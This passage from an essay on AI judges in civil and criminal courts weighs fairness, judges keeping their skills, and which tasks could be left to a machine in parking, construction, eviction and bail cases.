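Rehearings also need judges who know how to decide cases. Sales worries that courts will insist on human checking "while progressively eliminating the training" people need to do it. Lawyers learn by reading dozens of cases and making bad arguments, and he thinks some of them may have to train without AI. Briggs likewise doubts that judges who only review drafts will keep their skills. If machines decide the small cases, new judges will lose the cases they would have practised on. A court could reserve a share of small claims for human judges, which would maintain their skills and provide decisions to compare with the machine's.

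### One court for the poor and another for the rich?

A court that assigns small claims to an AI judge and large ones to a human judge will mostly sort people by wealth, since poor people's disputes tend to involve less money. Critics can fairly call this two-tier justice. Charging extra for a human judge would make it worse, because a tenant who couldn't afford the fee would have to accept the AI judge, while her landlord could pay for a human.

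The existing system also serves some people worse than others. In his 2016 review of the civil courts in England and Wales, Briggs identified poor access to justice for small and moderate claims as their main weakness. Lawyers cost too much for the sums at stake, and a party who loses may have to pay the other side's costs. Some people whose cases would go to an AI judge now get no decision at all. For someone whose landlord has kept a deposit of 400, a decent AI ruling next week may be much better than a hearing she can't afford.

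That argument supports adding an AI judge to what people already have, but it is a poor reason to take human judges away. An AI court that began as an extra option could become an excuse to close hearing rooms. Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, warns in *Intelligence v Independence* (Rozenberg) that if courts buy and evaluate AI mainly to improve efficiency, managers' aims may override the courts' constitutional role. The danger is greatest for people with little political influence, who are also the most likely to have small claims.

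Assigning cases by subject would be fairer than assigning them by the parties' wealth. If a machine decides parking appeals, it should decide the millionaire's as well as the tenant's, and both should be able to get a free human rehearing. The penalty still wouldn't hurt them equally, but people with influence would have a reason to care whether the machine worked.

### Four cases

The conditions give quite different results for a parking penalty, a construction invoice, the eviction and a decision on bail.

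| | Parking penalty | Construction invoice | Eviction | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is consent realistic? | Yes, if the driver chooses after getting the penalty | Yes, between firms with a real choice | Rarely | Hardly, for someone in custody |
| What could the loser lose? | A small sum, which may still hurt | Money, occasionally the business | A home | Liberty |
| Can a court undo a mistake? | Yes, if it stops enforcement in time | Usually, by ordering repayment | Often not | No, it can't return time in jail |
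| How much discretion is there? | Little | Some, over quality or delay | A lot | A lot |
| When should a human take over? | Disputed facts or hardship | Alleged fraud or evidence that needs a site visit | Any sign of serious harm | Whenever jail is possible |
| Would a full rehearing help? | Yes, if it is free | Yes, after provisional payment | Only before the bailiff comes | Only within hours |
| What could a court leave to AI? | The first decision | The decision, if both agree | Checking the rent account | At most, some releases |

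The parking penalty comes closest to meeting every condition. A machine could check the time, the place and the permit, and refer the case to a human if the driver disputed the facts or had a compelling excuse. The tenant's trip to the hospital should count as one. The court would need to test the system on real appeals first, and the council that collects the penalties shouldn't control it.

Suppose a plastering firm bills a main contractor 18,000 and the contractor says the walls are uneven. Deciding whether the work is of "reasonable quality" takes judgment, so the case fails a strict requirement that there be no discretion. But both firms can freely choose an AI judge, and the consequences are mostly financial and fall on them. Their consent can make up for some uncertainty about how the AI applies the standard. A court shouldn't impose the same system on a self-employed plasterer who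 had to accept the contractor's terms to get the work.

Bail decisions fail nearly every condition. The difficulty, as with the New York algorithm, is what an algorithm's scores leave out. The Indian Supreme Court judge Vikram Nath gave a different reason. According to Arvind, in *AI can aid judiciary but not replace judges*, he said that a judge may grant bail to nine co-accused and refuse the tenth, and that AI cannot make that distinction. But an algorithm can easily give ten defendants different scores.

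A legislature might let a machine release defendants but never jail them. Anyone the machine didn't release would go before a judge as usual. This would spare some people a night in a cell and couldn't wrongly jail anyone, though it could release someone who then hurt a witness. If the law already requires release for a given charge, the machine would only be applying a rule. For other charges, the legislature would have to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

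In the eviction case, a machine could safely do part of the work. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports Vos's view that AI is ideally suited to sorting out complicated payment records in rent disputes. Here, the machine might find the two payments that the landlord's bank rejected. If the landlord's own figures showed that nothing was owed, the machine could also reject his claim, since he could correct the figures and apply again. The proportionality clause should stay with a judge who has the whole file, because an eviction is hard to undo and nobody has shown that a machine can weigh its effects.

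AI might help the tenant more before the case reaches the judge. Vos says that tenants who represent themselves often struggle to explain their situation, and that AI can help turn what they say into a legal defence. Baroness Carr, England's most senior judge, told a parliamentary committee that many judges find submissions written with AI shorter and easier to follow (Legal Cheek, *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions*, 2026). If a chatbot asked the tenant whether anyone in the flat was ill, the hospital could appear in the first paragraph of her defence instead of in a note stapled to a form.
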